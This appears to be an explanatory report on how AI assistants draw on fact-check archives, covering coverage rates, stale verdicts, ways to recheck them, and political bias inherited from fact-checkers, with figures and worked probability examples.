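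Coverage is usually much lower than 47%, which makes a missing verdict even less informative. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate. In Wack and Warren's data, 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a publicly visible note, as did 1.6% of those it judged true. The lack of a visible note therefore raises the chance that a post is true only from 51.4% to 52.8%.

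It is also a mistake to treat a claim as false because it resembles claims that fact-checkers have debunked. In an archive where 88% of the verdicts are "false", the entry closest to almost any claim will be a debunking, whether the claim is true or not. False claims also often resemble true ones. For example, a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight in 2026, and an AI-generated picture of the cabin window circulated online. If someone asks whether the incident happened, the nearest match may be a fact-check of the fake picture, but the right answer is yes.

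The skew can also mislead developers who test an assistant on posts from the archive, because it raises *w*, the chance that a verdict on the wrong claim happens to give the right answer. If both the posts and the verdicts have the same mix as the MultiClaim sample, a verdict picked at random would be right about 78% of the time. With real users, half of whose claims are true, it would be right about 47% of the time.

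### How many questions have an applicable verdict

Two of these studies measured coverage directly:

| Claims | What counted as coverage | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 135 election rumors, 2022 | A professional fact-check, however late | 47% |
| 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about, 2026 | Any Community Note, visible or not | 15.6% |
| The same posts | A visible Community Note | 3.3% |
| The same posts | A note already visible when a user first asked | 0.2% |

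The election figure is probably near the top of the range, because the rumors had all drawn attention, they concerned a national election, and the United States has more fact-checking organizations than any other country. Wack and colleagues did set a fairly strict standard, counting only fact-checks that were in the first ten Google results and came from sources with high credibility ratings. But they also counted late fact-checks. The median fact-check appeared four days after the rumor, when 79% of the posts about a typical rumor were already online.

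The Community Notes figures are lower partly because a note belongs to one post, while a single fact-check can cover every post that repeats a rumor. Volunteers write the notes, so they aren't a curated archive in the usual sense. Neither study measured the share of questions to a general-purpose assistant that a professional fact-check could answer, which is the figure a developer would most want.

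Coverage limits how much an archive can improve an assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when it has an applicable verdict. With 47% coverage, its overall accuracy would be about 84%. With 3.3% coverage, it would be less than 76%, and hardly any user would notice the improvement.

Coverage varies by subject. Volunteers had written notes on about 20% of the posts about politics and 22% of those about health, but on only 11% of the posts about the economy or sports. Volunteers also choose different posts from the ones users ask about. In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) compared 558,190 notes with an equal number of users' requests for notes. The posts users asked about averaged 4.8 million views, while those volunteers wrote notes on averaged 2.2 million. A post is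 counted once for each request, so a few very popular posts may account for much of the difference.

When X showed requests for notes to its most experienced volunteers, they wrote notes sooner. This supports Snopes' practice of taking topics from the questions that FactBot couldn't answer. But requests reveal only part of what people want to know. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that only 11.2% of the posts people asked Grok about had received a request for a note.

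### Claims that are too new

People often ask an assistant about a rumor while it is still spreading, before anyone has checked it. To test how chatbots handle such questions, Full Fact's reporters began in February 2026 to ask Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

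Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said the fake picture of the Ryanair window was real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT named the street and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Other errors concerned written claims. For example, Grok accepted an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for a government office there had begun before Andy Burnham became a member of Parliament.

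Of the 39 errors, 33 came before Full Fact had published its article and six came after. Five of the six were old errors that at least one model repeated:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the footage of the market fire AI-generated.
- The same model still said that a video of a September 2025 march showed one from May 2026.
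- Grok still said that an AI-generated video of a protest over the cost of living was real.
- Grok also still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

The sixth was new. Grok had falsely said that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, accused the UK of losing its moral compass. It stopped saying this after Full Fact's article appeared, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

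The models often cited Full Fact in their corrected answers, so its articles probably caused many of the improvements. But other outlets may have debunked some of the same claims in the meantime, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. The 39 errors also can't be converted into an error rate, because Full Fact didn't report how many answers were correct.

The companies disputed the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developers' interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That could matter a lot, because a model that can't open a picture has to guess from the text around it. Google said, in effect, that two of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in its own retest. But that retest came after Full Fact had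 contacted Google, when fact-checks were already online, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

### Verdicts that exist but go unused

Before Full Fact published an article, the chatbots had no Full Fact verdict to use. Some still got the answer wrong after it was published. A user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, but the remedies are different. When no verdict exists, the remedy is more fact-checking, or an assistant that can judge the claim well by itself. An assistant that fails to use an existing verdict needs better search, or a model that gives more weight to what it finds.

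Developers can measure an archive's coverage separately from how often the assistant uses it. To measure coverage, they can take a sample of users' questions, have people search the archive by hand, and calculate the share of questions with an applicable verdict. They can then check how often the assistant uses those verdicts. In the PolitiFact experiment, every claim had a matching article, but GPT-4o Search linked to it in fewer than half of its answers.

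Sometimes an assistant doesn't have permission to use a verdict. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations. About 15% said they blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and another 23% weren't sure. A quarter required permission or payment for reuse of their work, and 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company.

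In Community Notes, volunteers can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules never allow the public to see it, however helpful other volunteers find it. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's study, while only 968 posts had a visible note of any kind. X publishes the hidden notes as data, so an assistant could read them and find some of the true verdicts that other archives lack.

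### Are archives growing or shrinking?

The stock of verdicts is still growing, because fact-checkers add new articles and most old ones stay online. The number of people adding to it has probably started to fall. Ryan counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. *The Washington Post* ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when Glenn Kessler left the paper.

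A loss of 27 projects out of 464 is small, but the number of projects is a poor measure of output, since a team that loses half its staff still counts as one project. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 38% of organizations cut full-time staff in 2025 and 23% added some, compared with 15% and 43% the year before.

Funding from technology companies accounts for much of this. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in early 2025 but kept it elsewhere. Its payments made up 34% of the average organization's revenue that year, down from 46% in 2024. Logically Facts, an Irish fact-checker, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. Google also withdrew support from Full Fact (2025), which had received more than £1 million from Google or funds it supports the previous year.

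The survey also found that fewer organizations were checking claims in each subject it asked about. The share checking climate science claims fell from 75% to 56%, and the share checking public health claims fell from 96% to 86%. These figures count organizations, not articles, so a few large teams could have made up some of the difference. If they didn't, an assistant would still find old verdicts on climate claims that have circulated for years, but it would more often find nothing on new ones.

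## How do stored verdicts go out of date?

Fact-checkers leave most of their old articles online, so much of what an assistant finds in an archive will be years old. A *stale verdict* is one that has become outdated since publication because the facts or the evidence changed. The facts change when a government raises a benefit, for example. When scientists reconsider how a virus arose, only the evidence has changed. A verdict that was wrong from the start isn't stale, but it also misleads users who read it years later.

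### When the facts change

Barack Obama promised Americans, as a candidate and then as president, that if they liked their health care plan, they could keep it. PolitiFact rated the promise True in 2008, on the grounds that Obama was accurately describing his proposal, according to Reason's *PolitiFact's 2013 Lie of the Year Was Half True in 2012*. PolitiFact rated it Half True in August 2009 and June 2012, then named it the Lie of the Year in December 2013.

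Holan (2013) explained in *Lie of the Year* that Obama's law let insurers keep selling existing plans only under strict rules, which the government announced in June 2010. In the fall of 2013, insurers canceled plans that didn't meet the new standards, and about 4 million people received cancellation letters.

PolitiFact reported that many readers complained about the two Half True ratings still standing. But PolitiFact rates a statement by what was known at the time. An assistant that retrieved only the 2008 article would therefore tell a user that the promise was true.

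A critic writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that none of the key facts had changed since 2008, so PolitiFact had been wrong. That seems too harsh on the 2008 and 2009 ratings, since the rules that led to the cancellations didn't exist yet. The objection is stronger for the 2012 rating, because by then the rules had been public for two years and the health secretary had acknowledged that some plans would disappear. Still, the letters went to fewer than 2% of insured Americans, so "partly accurate" wasn't an absurd description. People can disagree about whether a verdict aged badly or was wrong from the start, even with the whole history on record.

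### When the evidence changes

In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made and came from a lab. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated this Pants on Fire for PolitiFact and wrote that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database on May 17, 2021. Its editors explained in a note that some of their sources had said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this was now more widely disputed. A few days earlier, 18 scientists had written to the journal *Science* calling for further investigation, as the conservative site Townhall (2021) reported.

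The origin of the virus was the same in 2021 as in 2020, but the experts were less sure of it. PolitiFact now called Yan's claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute, rather than true. The scientists' letter addressed a somewhat different claim, that an accidental release from a lab remained possible. A natural virus could also escape from a lab, as Funke's article had already allowed. So an assistant could err in either direction, by using the old rating to dismiss an accidental release or by treating its withdrawal as support for Yan.

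PolitiFact kept the original article on the page below the note, including the sentence that rates the claim Pants on Fire. A program that splits articles into short passages could easily retrieve that sentence without the note, and a copy of the archive made before May 2021 wouldn't contain the note.

Evidence can also change within days. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, and attributed 13 rating differences to this kind of timing. That is under 2%, but the comparison could detect outdated verdicts only when a second organization checked the same claim later.

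### When the verdict was wrong from the start

In December 2021 *The Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, published an interview with Yan, *Chinese Virologist Says Communist Regime Targeted Her for Exposing COVID-19 Origin* (Lucas, 2021). Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, rated the article "partly false" and then, on appeal, changed the rating to "missing context". The site reported the change in an update to the article and said it had added new material in response. The appeal therefore apparently concerned the original text, and Science Feedback seems to have decided that its first rating was too severe. This account comes from the outlet that received the rating, and it gives no reasons for the change.

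Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, looked at how often such revisions happen. They counted the corrections listed on the websites of 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The members' code requires them to correct every known mistake apart from typos and to mark updates with a note. Even so, the totals differ enormously:

| Organization | Fact-checks | Published corrections | Corrections per 100 fact-checks |
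|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECTIV | 2,232 | 231 | 10.3 |
| AFP | 7,474 | 259 | 3.5 |
| Full Fact | 8,212 | 72 | 0.9 |
| Fundación Maldita.es | 10,466 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Teyit | 5,887 | 0 | 0 |

The median organization published fewer than one correction per 100 fact-checks. CORRECTIV published hundreds of times as many corrections as Maldita, probably because it is much more willing to list its mistakes. Brautović and colleagues say their figures measure openness about errors, not the number of errors.

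Most corrections don't affect the conclusion. In a random sample of 299 corrections from 2024 and 2025, 57% were factual updates that left the conclusion alone, 21% fixed typos or style, and only 19% changed the verdict or the method behind it. If that last share holds for the median organization, fewer than two in 1,000 of its fact-checks have a recorded change to the verdict or method. Developers can't assume that the other 99.8% are still right, because fact-checkers can correct only what they notice.

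They also seem to notice mainly recent errors. More than a third of the corrections came within 24 hours of publication, and only about a quarter came after a week or more, with the longest taking several months. The lack of a correction note on a three-year-old article is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked it recently. Notes may also be hard for software to interpret, because 49 of the 62 organizations didn't clearly distinguish corrections from updates.

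### Why a fixed expiry date misses most stale verdicts

Giving each verdict an expiry date, say a year after publication, can work badly, as *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) shows. The paper looks at a public registry of software tools that AI agents can call, each listed with a description of up to 100 characters. Bharti's scanner uses a language model to judge each description for security problems, then stores the verdict with a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes whenever the text does. No person researched these verdicts, so the store isn't a curated archive, but the fingerprints allow an exact count of verdicts whose text has since changed. A similar count would be very hard to make for fact-checks.

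On July 28, 2026, 747 of the 18,543 stored verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of these had expired, so an assistant that trusted every unexpired verdict would have relayed the other 734.

About half of the stale verdicts, 379, were already out of date on the day the scanner produced them. The scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry, so it judged descriptions that publishers had already replaced. An expiry date counts from the day of judgment, so these verdicts look current. The other 368 went stale later, when publishers rewrote their descriptions.

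A shorter expiry period would have caught more of the 368, but inefficiently. Only 3.3% of descriptions change within 30 days, so if every verdict expired after 30 days, about 97% of the rechecks would find the same text. After a description changed, its old verdict would still stay in use for about 15 days on average.

Average rates of change are a poor guide to choosing the period. On a typical day, 1.47% of the registry's entries changed in some way, but Bharti found that only 12% had changed after 30 days. If all entries had been equally likely to change each day, the share would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%. It was lower because the same few entries kept changing. The 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes, while three-quarters of entries didn't change at all in almost 89 days. Fact-checks are probably uneven in a similar way. A verdict on the current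 inflation rate could be out of date next month, while one on an old photograph may stay correct forever.

The 13 is less striking than it looks, because the store's recorded history covers only about two months and few verdicts of any kind may have expired by then. Outsiders also can't verify the counts, since Bharti hasn't released the store. A changed description doesn't always call for a different verdict, as the publisher may only have fixed a typo. Even with these caveats, the expiry date doesn't help with the 379 verdicts that were already out of date when the scanner made them.

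### Old information in the assistant itself

An assistant that distrusts an old verdict can't assume that its own knowledge is newer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's October 2026 benchmark report, covers a test in which fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five scoring criteria was timeliness, which covered whether an answer was current and whether the model recognized that its knowledge might be old.

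Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact worried most about facts that affect people's rights or entitlements. Voting is one such right. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) describes an earlier test on the European election, in which some problems came from outdated data and some answers would have invalidated the vote of anyone who followed them.

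An assistant's own accuracy can fall with time, as a stored verdict's can. PolitiFact's 2012 article at least has a publication date, but a benefit rate that a model learned in training usually has no date attached.

Giving the model documents doesn't help if the search returns an old version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions, so embedding search can't determine which one is in force. The paper cites VersionRAG, which records how documents change between versions and correctly answered 90% of the questions in a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Without such records, a model could do worse with the archive than without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is named after this problem,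 in which an outdated document overrides an answer the model had right.

Retracted papers are a further problem in medical collections. An ordinary RAG system treats a retracted study as no less credible than a rigorous replication, according to Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*. Their system has a language model check each paper against 11 criteria, such as whether the sample was large enough and how the researchers handled missing data. Its F1 scores were 10 to 14 points higher than the next-best method's on each of four collections, but still only 0.53 to 0.65. Checking a list of retractions would be a simpler first step, though it would miss bad papers that nobody has retracted. An audit of methods could be useful for catching those.

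### Remedies and what they cost

Showing a verdict's date takes almost no effort. Someone who asks about the White Sox's playoff chances can tell from "PolitiFact, September 2009" that the verdict is old. But users still have to work out whether anything relevant has changed. A program may also need to open the article to find the date, since the ClaimReview fields may not include it. Snopes also has an "outdated" rating, which is more informative than a date, but someone has to revisit the article to apply it.

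Expiry periods work better if they depend on the kind of claim. A developer might start from something like this untested schedule:

| Kind of claim | Example | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | Congress voted itself a pay raise in 2022 | When a correction or new evidence appears |
| Latest official figure | Oregon is the most trade-dependent state | When new figures come out |
| Rule or entitlement | Voters need to show ID | When the law changes, and before each election |
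| Disputed science | The virus came from a lab | Every few months, and after any major review |
| Breaking rumor | A celebrity fell ill after a vaccine | Daily at first |

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting procedures differ between American states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. One expiry date for every verdict on voting would be wrong in many places, so setting these dates takes local knowledge.

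Sorting claims takes work, and it fails when a change is unexpected. In September 2020, a careful editor could have classified Yan's claim as settled science. Past changes don't identify all the risky entries either. In Bharti's data, a description that had changed before was about five times as likely to change again. But rechecking the 5% of entries with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known entries whose descriptions changed next. Most of the entries it would have missed had never changed before.

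Bharti recommends rechecking a verdict as soon as its underlying text changes, and also rechecking the whole store regularly. About 39 descriptions change each day, while a weekly sweep of all 19,000 entries takes about 2,700 rechecks a day. For the Oregon verdict, a program could monitor the table of state exports that the fact-checkers used. Trivial edits can cause false alarms, though. Stray spaces caused 34 of the first 781 mismatches Bharti found. The method also can't monitor an interview, and it would have missed the letter in *Science*, because other scientists could dispute the sources PolitiFact had cited without those sources changing.

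Rechecking old verdicts also takes staff time. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center noted that a database for automated fact-checking must "update continuously", but organizations that are losing staff might reasonably prefer to work on new claims.

Searching before relaying a verdict can catch changes that nobody at the archive has noticed. But it adds time and expense to every question, and poor search results can lower accuracy, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8. A narrower search, for what has changed since the verdict's date rather than whether the claim is true, should be safer. The assistant can look first for a later fact-check, a correction or a new edition of the data.

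### Does a three-year-old verdict still hold?

In 2022 a rumor spread that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. Lee and colleagues describe how Snopes rated it False and PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact also considered an increase in lawmakers' office budgets. Suppose two users ask an assistant about this in 2025.

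Suppose a user asks whether Congress voted itself a raise in 2022, and the stored verdict is three years old. Its age hardly matters, because nothing Congress did afterwards could change the answer. The assistant should check for a correction or a later fact-check and, if it finds neither, repeat the verdict.

The other user asks whether members of Congress still earn what they did in 2009. The fact-checks support this, but only up to 2022. To estimate *v*, the chance that the verdict is correct today, suppose their finding had a 95% chance of being correct at the time. Salaries had then stayed the same for 13 years. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly chance of a change as equally likely at the outset, gives the probability that something unchanged for *n* years stays unchanged for *k* more:

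(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

With *n* = 13 and *k* = 3, this is 14/17, or about 0.82, so *v* is about 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78. If the match is certain and the assistant's own judgment is right 75% of the time, deferring is slightly better than judging for itself. But 0.78 is below the 0.8 threshold from the earlier examples, so the assistant shouldn't give the verdict yet.

It can look up the current salary. Suppose this search reports "no change" 98% of the time when pay really hasn't changed, and 10% of the time when it has. If it finds no change, the probability that pay stayed the same rises to

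(0.82 × 0.98)/(0.82 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.10) ≈ 0.98.

Multiplying by 0.95 again gives about 0.93, well above the threshold. The assistant can now answer yes and give the fact-check along with the date of the salary figure.

An answer with a 93% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.93 − 4 × 0.07 = 0.65 on the earlier scale, where a wrong answer scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. The search would find no change about 82% of the time, so it is worth at least 0.53 on average, minus the time and money it takes. For a question about a 1969 event, the same search would add almost nothing.

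If the search shows that salaries have risen, the assistant should answer from the new figure and mention that the fact-checks predate the increase. If the search shows only that office budgets have grown again, the assistant should keep its answer, because the fact-checkers had already separated those budgets from salaries. An assistant that started from scratch might miss that distinction.

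## Whose bias does an assistant inherit from an archive?

An assistant could match every claim perfectly, repeat only correct and current verdicts, and still give politically slanted answers. If fact-checkers examine one party's false claims more often than the other's, users will hear more about that party's mistakes. This is one form of *inherited bias*, a slant in an assistant's answers that comes from the archives it uses. Fact-checkers could also rate similar claims more harshly when one party makes them, and a developer or search program could choose archives that all lean the same way.

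### What a count of "False" ratings can't tell us

Suppose an archive holds 60 "False" verdicts on claims by party A and 30 on claims by party B. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Party | False claims made | Share checked | "False" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes more false claims | A | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| | B | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Fact-checkers look harder at A | A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
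| | B | 100 | 30% | 30 |

If every verdict in an archive is correct, a user who asks about one checked claim can get the right answer, but uneven checking can still bias the assistant's answers across many claims. Suppose fact-checkers check 60% of party A's false claims and 30% of party B's, and the assistant is right 95% of the time with a verdict and 75% without one. It will then correctly reject 87% of A's false claims but only 81% of B's. An assistant that counted verdicts to work out which party lies more would do worse, because it would name A even if the parties were equally honest.

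Real archives have the same problem. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for the names of 3,703 politicians in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. The politicians counted are the people a statement is about, not the people who made it. For example, one false statement accused John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, of rigging polls by oversampling Democrats.

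False statements that named politicians also tended to favor Republicans. Chuai and colleagues consider two explanations. Earlier research found that people on the right are more likely to believe and share misinformation, and fact-checkers may also target the right more often. The data can't separate these explanations because it includes only statements that fact-checkers had already selected.

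Someone other than the fact-checkers would have to measure selection bias, by drawing a random sample of both parties' statements and checking all of them to the same standard. Researchers could measure rating bias by giving editors the same statement and evidence with the speaker's party hidden or switched.

*The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column came fairly close to removing selection of which claims to check when it tried to assess everything Donald Trump claimed as president, and it recorded 30,573 false or misleading statements. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same team used the same procedure for the first 100 days of Trump's and Joe Biden's presidencies, and its count for Trump was much higher. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two men, though the ratings could still be biased.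 The gap is also weak evidence about their parties, since Trump may not be a typical Republican.

### How often fact-checkers agree

If one organization's ratings were biased, other fact-checkers checking the same claims should sometimes disagree with it. Michelle Amazeen, a communications scholar, compared fact-checks of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, treating all degrees of inaccuracy as the same result. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures for ads from both campaigns.

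Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, used a stricter test, comparing how PolitiFact and the *Post* rated statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. The *Post*'s ratings run up to four "Pinocchios" for the worst falsehoods. Lee and colleagues compared Snopes and PolitiFact on all subjects, and Markowitz and colleagues compared how severely PolitiFact and the *Post* rated Trump's false statements.

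| Study | Claims compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | 150 claims in campaign ads | 95% to 100% agreement, depending on the year and the organizations |
| Lim | 77 claims by candidates | Same rating for 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 claims on any subject | Same rating for 521 (70%) |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 statements by Trump | Correlation of 0.45 between severity ratings |

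The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative site, cites Lim's 49 out of 77 to argue that fact-checking is subjective. It also gives her *Cohen's kappa*, a measure that allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Lim's kappa was 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 31% agreement. The two organizations agreed clearly more often than that, but their rate was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

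An early draft of Lim's paper, which led to headlines such as "Great, Even Fact-Checkers Can't Agree On What Is True", reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017) pointed out that none had. Lim had merged five rating levels into two, so neighboring ratings, such as Half True from PolitiFact and Three Pinocchios from the *Post*, could count as a complete contradiction. Neither organization rated a claim entirely true when the other gave it either of the two lowest ratings. Poynter has an interest in the matter, since it later took over PolitiFact, but the draft's own tables support its objection.

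Lee and colleagues examined all 228 cases in which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings. They attributed 98 to differences between the rating systems, since Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned". In another 57, the sites had rated different claims. For example, Snopes confirmed that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one person died that day. Excluding those cases, the sites gave the same rating to 521 of 594 claims, or 88%.

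Lee and colleagues counted only one real conflict among the rest. In a 2014 column, the Republican politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took this to refer to immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to include any American.

One conflict in 749 probably understates how often the fact-checkers disagreed. Lee and colleagues attributed 59 cases to differences of focus instead of counting them as conflicts, but choosing what to focus on is part of a fact-checker's judgment and could be biased. In *Matching claims appendix for "'Fact checking' fact checkers"* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues also report that only 75% of their matching program's matches were right when they tested it on Lim's hand-matched claims. Some of the 521 agreements may therefore concern different claims that both happened to be false.

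### Why the middle ratings are less reliable

Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on ratings such as Half True and Mostly False. In the Trump comparison, they agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the *Post* gave a nearly random spread of Pinocchios to statements that PolitiFact rated Half True.

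Fact-checkers disagreed about Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after he failed to build a golf course on it. PolitiFact thought this made the claim half true, while the *Washington Post* gave it four Pinocchios.

One fact is often enough to refute a plain falsehood, for example that a vote never took place. With a half-truth, editors must decide how much an exaggeration or omission matters, and they can agree on every fact and still choose different ratings. Lim suggests that politicians make this harder by being deliberately ambiguous.

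The rating scales also contribute to disagreement between fact-checkers. A small difference in strictness can move a middle rating in either direction, but a rating at the end of a scale in only one. Ratings on different scales also don't match one to one. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that the Washington Post's Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False on PolitiFact's scale.

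The choice of archive will therefore seldom change an assistant's answer when the rating is "False", but it often will when the rating is "Half True". With a middle rating, the assistant should tell the user what the speaker got right and what they left out. A user who cares more about the award than the exaggeration can then disagree with the *Post* without disputing any facts.

### The case against fact-checkers, and their reply

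Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to the whole method of fact-checking. They complain that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and that they rate predictions. In 2008, for example, PolitiFact rated Barack Obama's promise that people could keep their health care plans, before anyone could check whether they would. Uscinski and Butler think both practices assume that facts are never ambiguous, so any politician who reads them differently must be lying.

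Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently and generalized too far from anecdotes. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers largely agreed. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

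A small calculation supports his point. Suppose two archives are each right about 90% of true-or-false claims. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of claims and are right about 99% of those. If instead a shared bias makes both get the same 5% of claims wrong, and their other errors are independent, they agree on 91% of claims but are right about only 94% of those. The archives agree more often because of the shared bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is correct.

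Evidence from people with different politics is therefore more useful. The Patriot Post describes a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople did as well as professional fact-checkers. If the professionals' verdicts mostly reflected a shared slant, a balanced group would probably have reached different ones. But matching the professionals wasn't a very high standard, because all three fact-checkers in the study agreed on only 49.3% of 207 articles.

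The dispute became much more consequential in January 2025, when Meta dropped its American fact-checkers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created", according to UTS (2025), an Australian university. These charges are separate, because fact-checkers could lose the trust of one party's supporters either by being unfair or by fairly correcting that party more often. An assistant that repeats their verdicts may lose those users' trust in either case.

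Fact-checkers reply that they follow published rules. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, describe the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members commit to fairness, openness about their sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections. Independent assessors check each applicant. Meta required its partners to be certified by this network or to belong to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Fact-checkers also point out that they only judged whether posts were accurate, while Meta decided what to do with those judgments.

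The code gives developers a reasonable minimum standard for choosing an archive. Assessors can confirm that an organization publishes its sources and discloses its funding, but they can't easily tell whether it overlooked a hundred false claims by one party, because there are no articles about those claims to inspect.

Critics also object to the evidence in particular articles. The think tank AEI argues that FactCheck.org called Trump's justification for higher tariffs on European goods misleading based on one economist's remark and vague references to others. AEI considers this an appeal to authority, not proof. An assistant that repeated the verdict would defer to that economist without naming them. AEI thinks better of PolitiFact, which it says often sticks to statements that people can verify.

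### Which archives an assistant consults

The developers of a tool like FactBot choose its archive, but when a chatbot searches the web, the model and the search program choose its sources. DeVerna and colleagues analyzed the websites that OpenAI's two search models cited in the same experiment in which PolitiFact's archive greatly raised the models' scores. Google's models cited too few for a similar analysis.

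Both OpenAI models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact came first, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also prominent. DeVerna and colleagues gave each site two scores:

- *Reliability* was NewsGuard's rating, from 0 to 100.
- *Political leaning* depended on who had shared links to the site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. A site that only Democrats shared would score −1, and one that only Republicans shared would score +1.

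The most common combination of scores was a reliability of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's. Nearly 99% of the cited sources counted as generally credible, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The leftward lean remained when DeVerna and colleagues removed PolitiFact from the data and when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another set.

This measures a site's audience, not its content. A site that corrected both parties equally would still score as left-leaning if Republicans shared its articles less than Democrats did. PolitiFact also selected the claims the models were asked about, which may have affected which other sites they found.

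DeVerna and colleagues do not determine the cause. The models or their search programs could be biased, or accurate sources could tend to have left-leaning audiences. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model pairs of articles that are equally accurate about a claim but come from sites with different audiences, and count how often it cites each kind.

The Community Notes that volunteers write on X offer some indirect evidence for the second explanation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier analyses in which most of the sources cited in notes were also trustworthy, left-leaning news outlets. This pattern arose without a language model choosing the sources, though the volunteers may have had their own slant.

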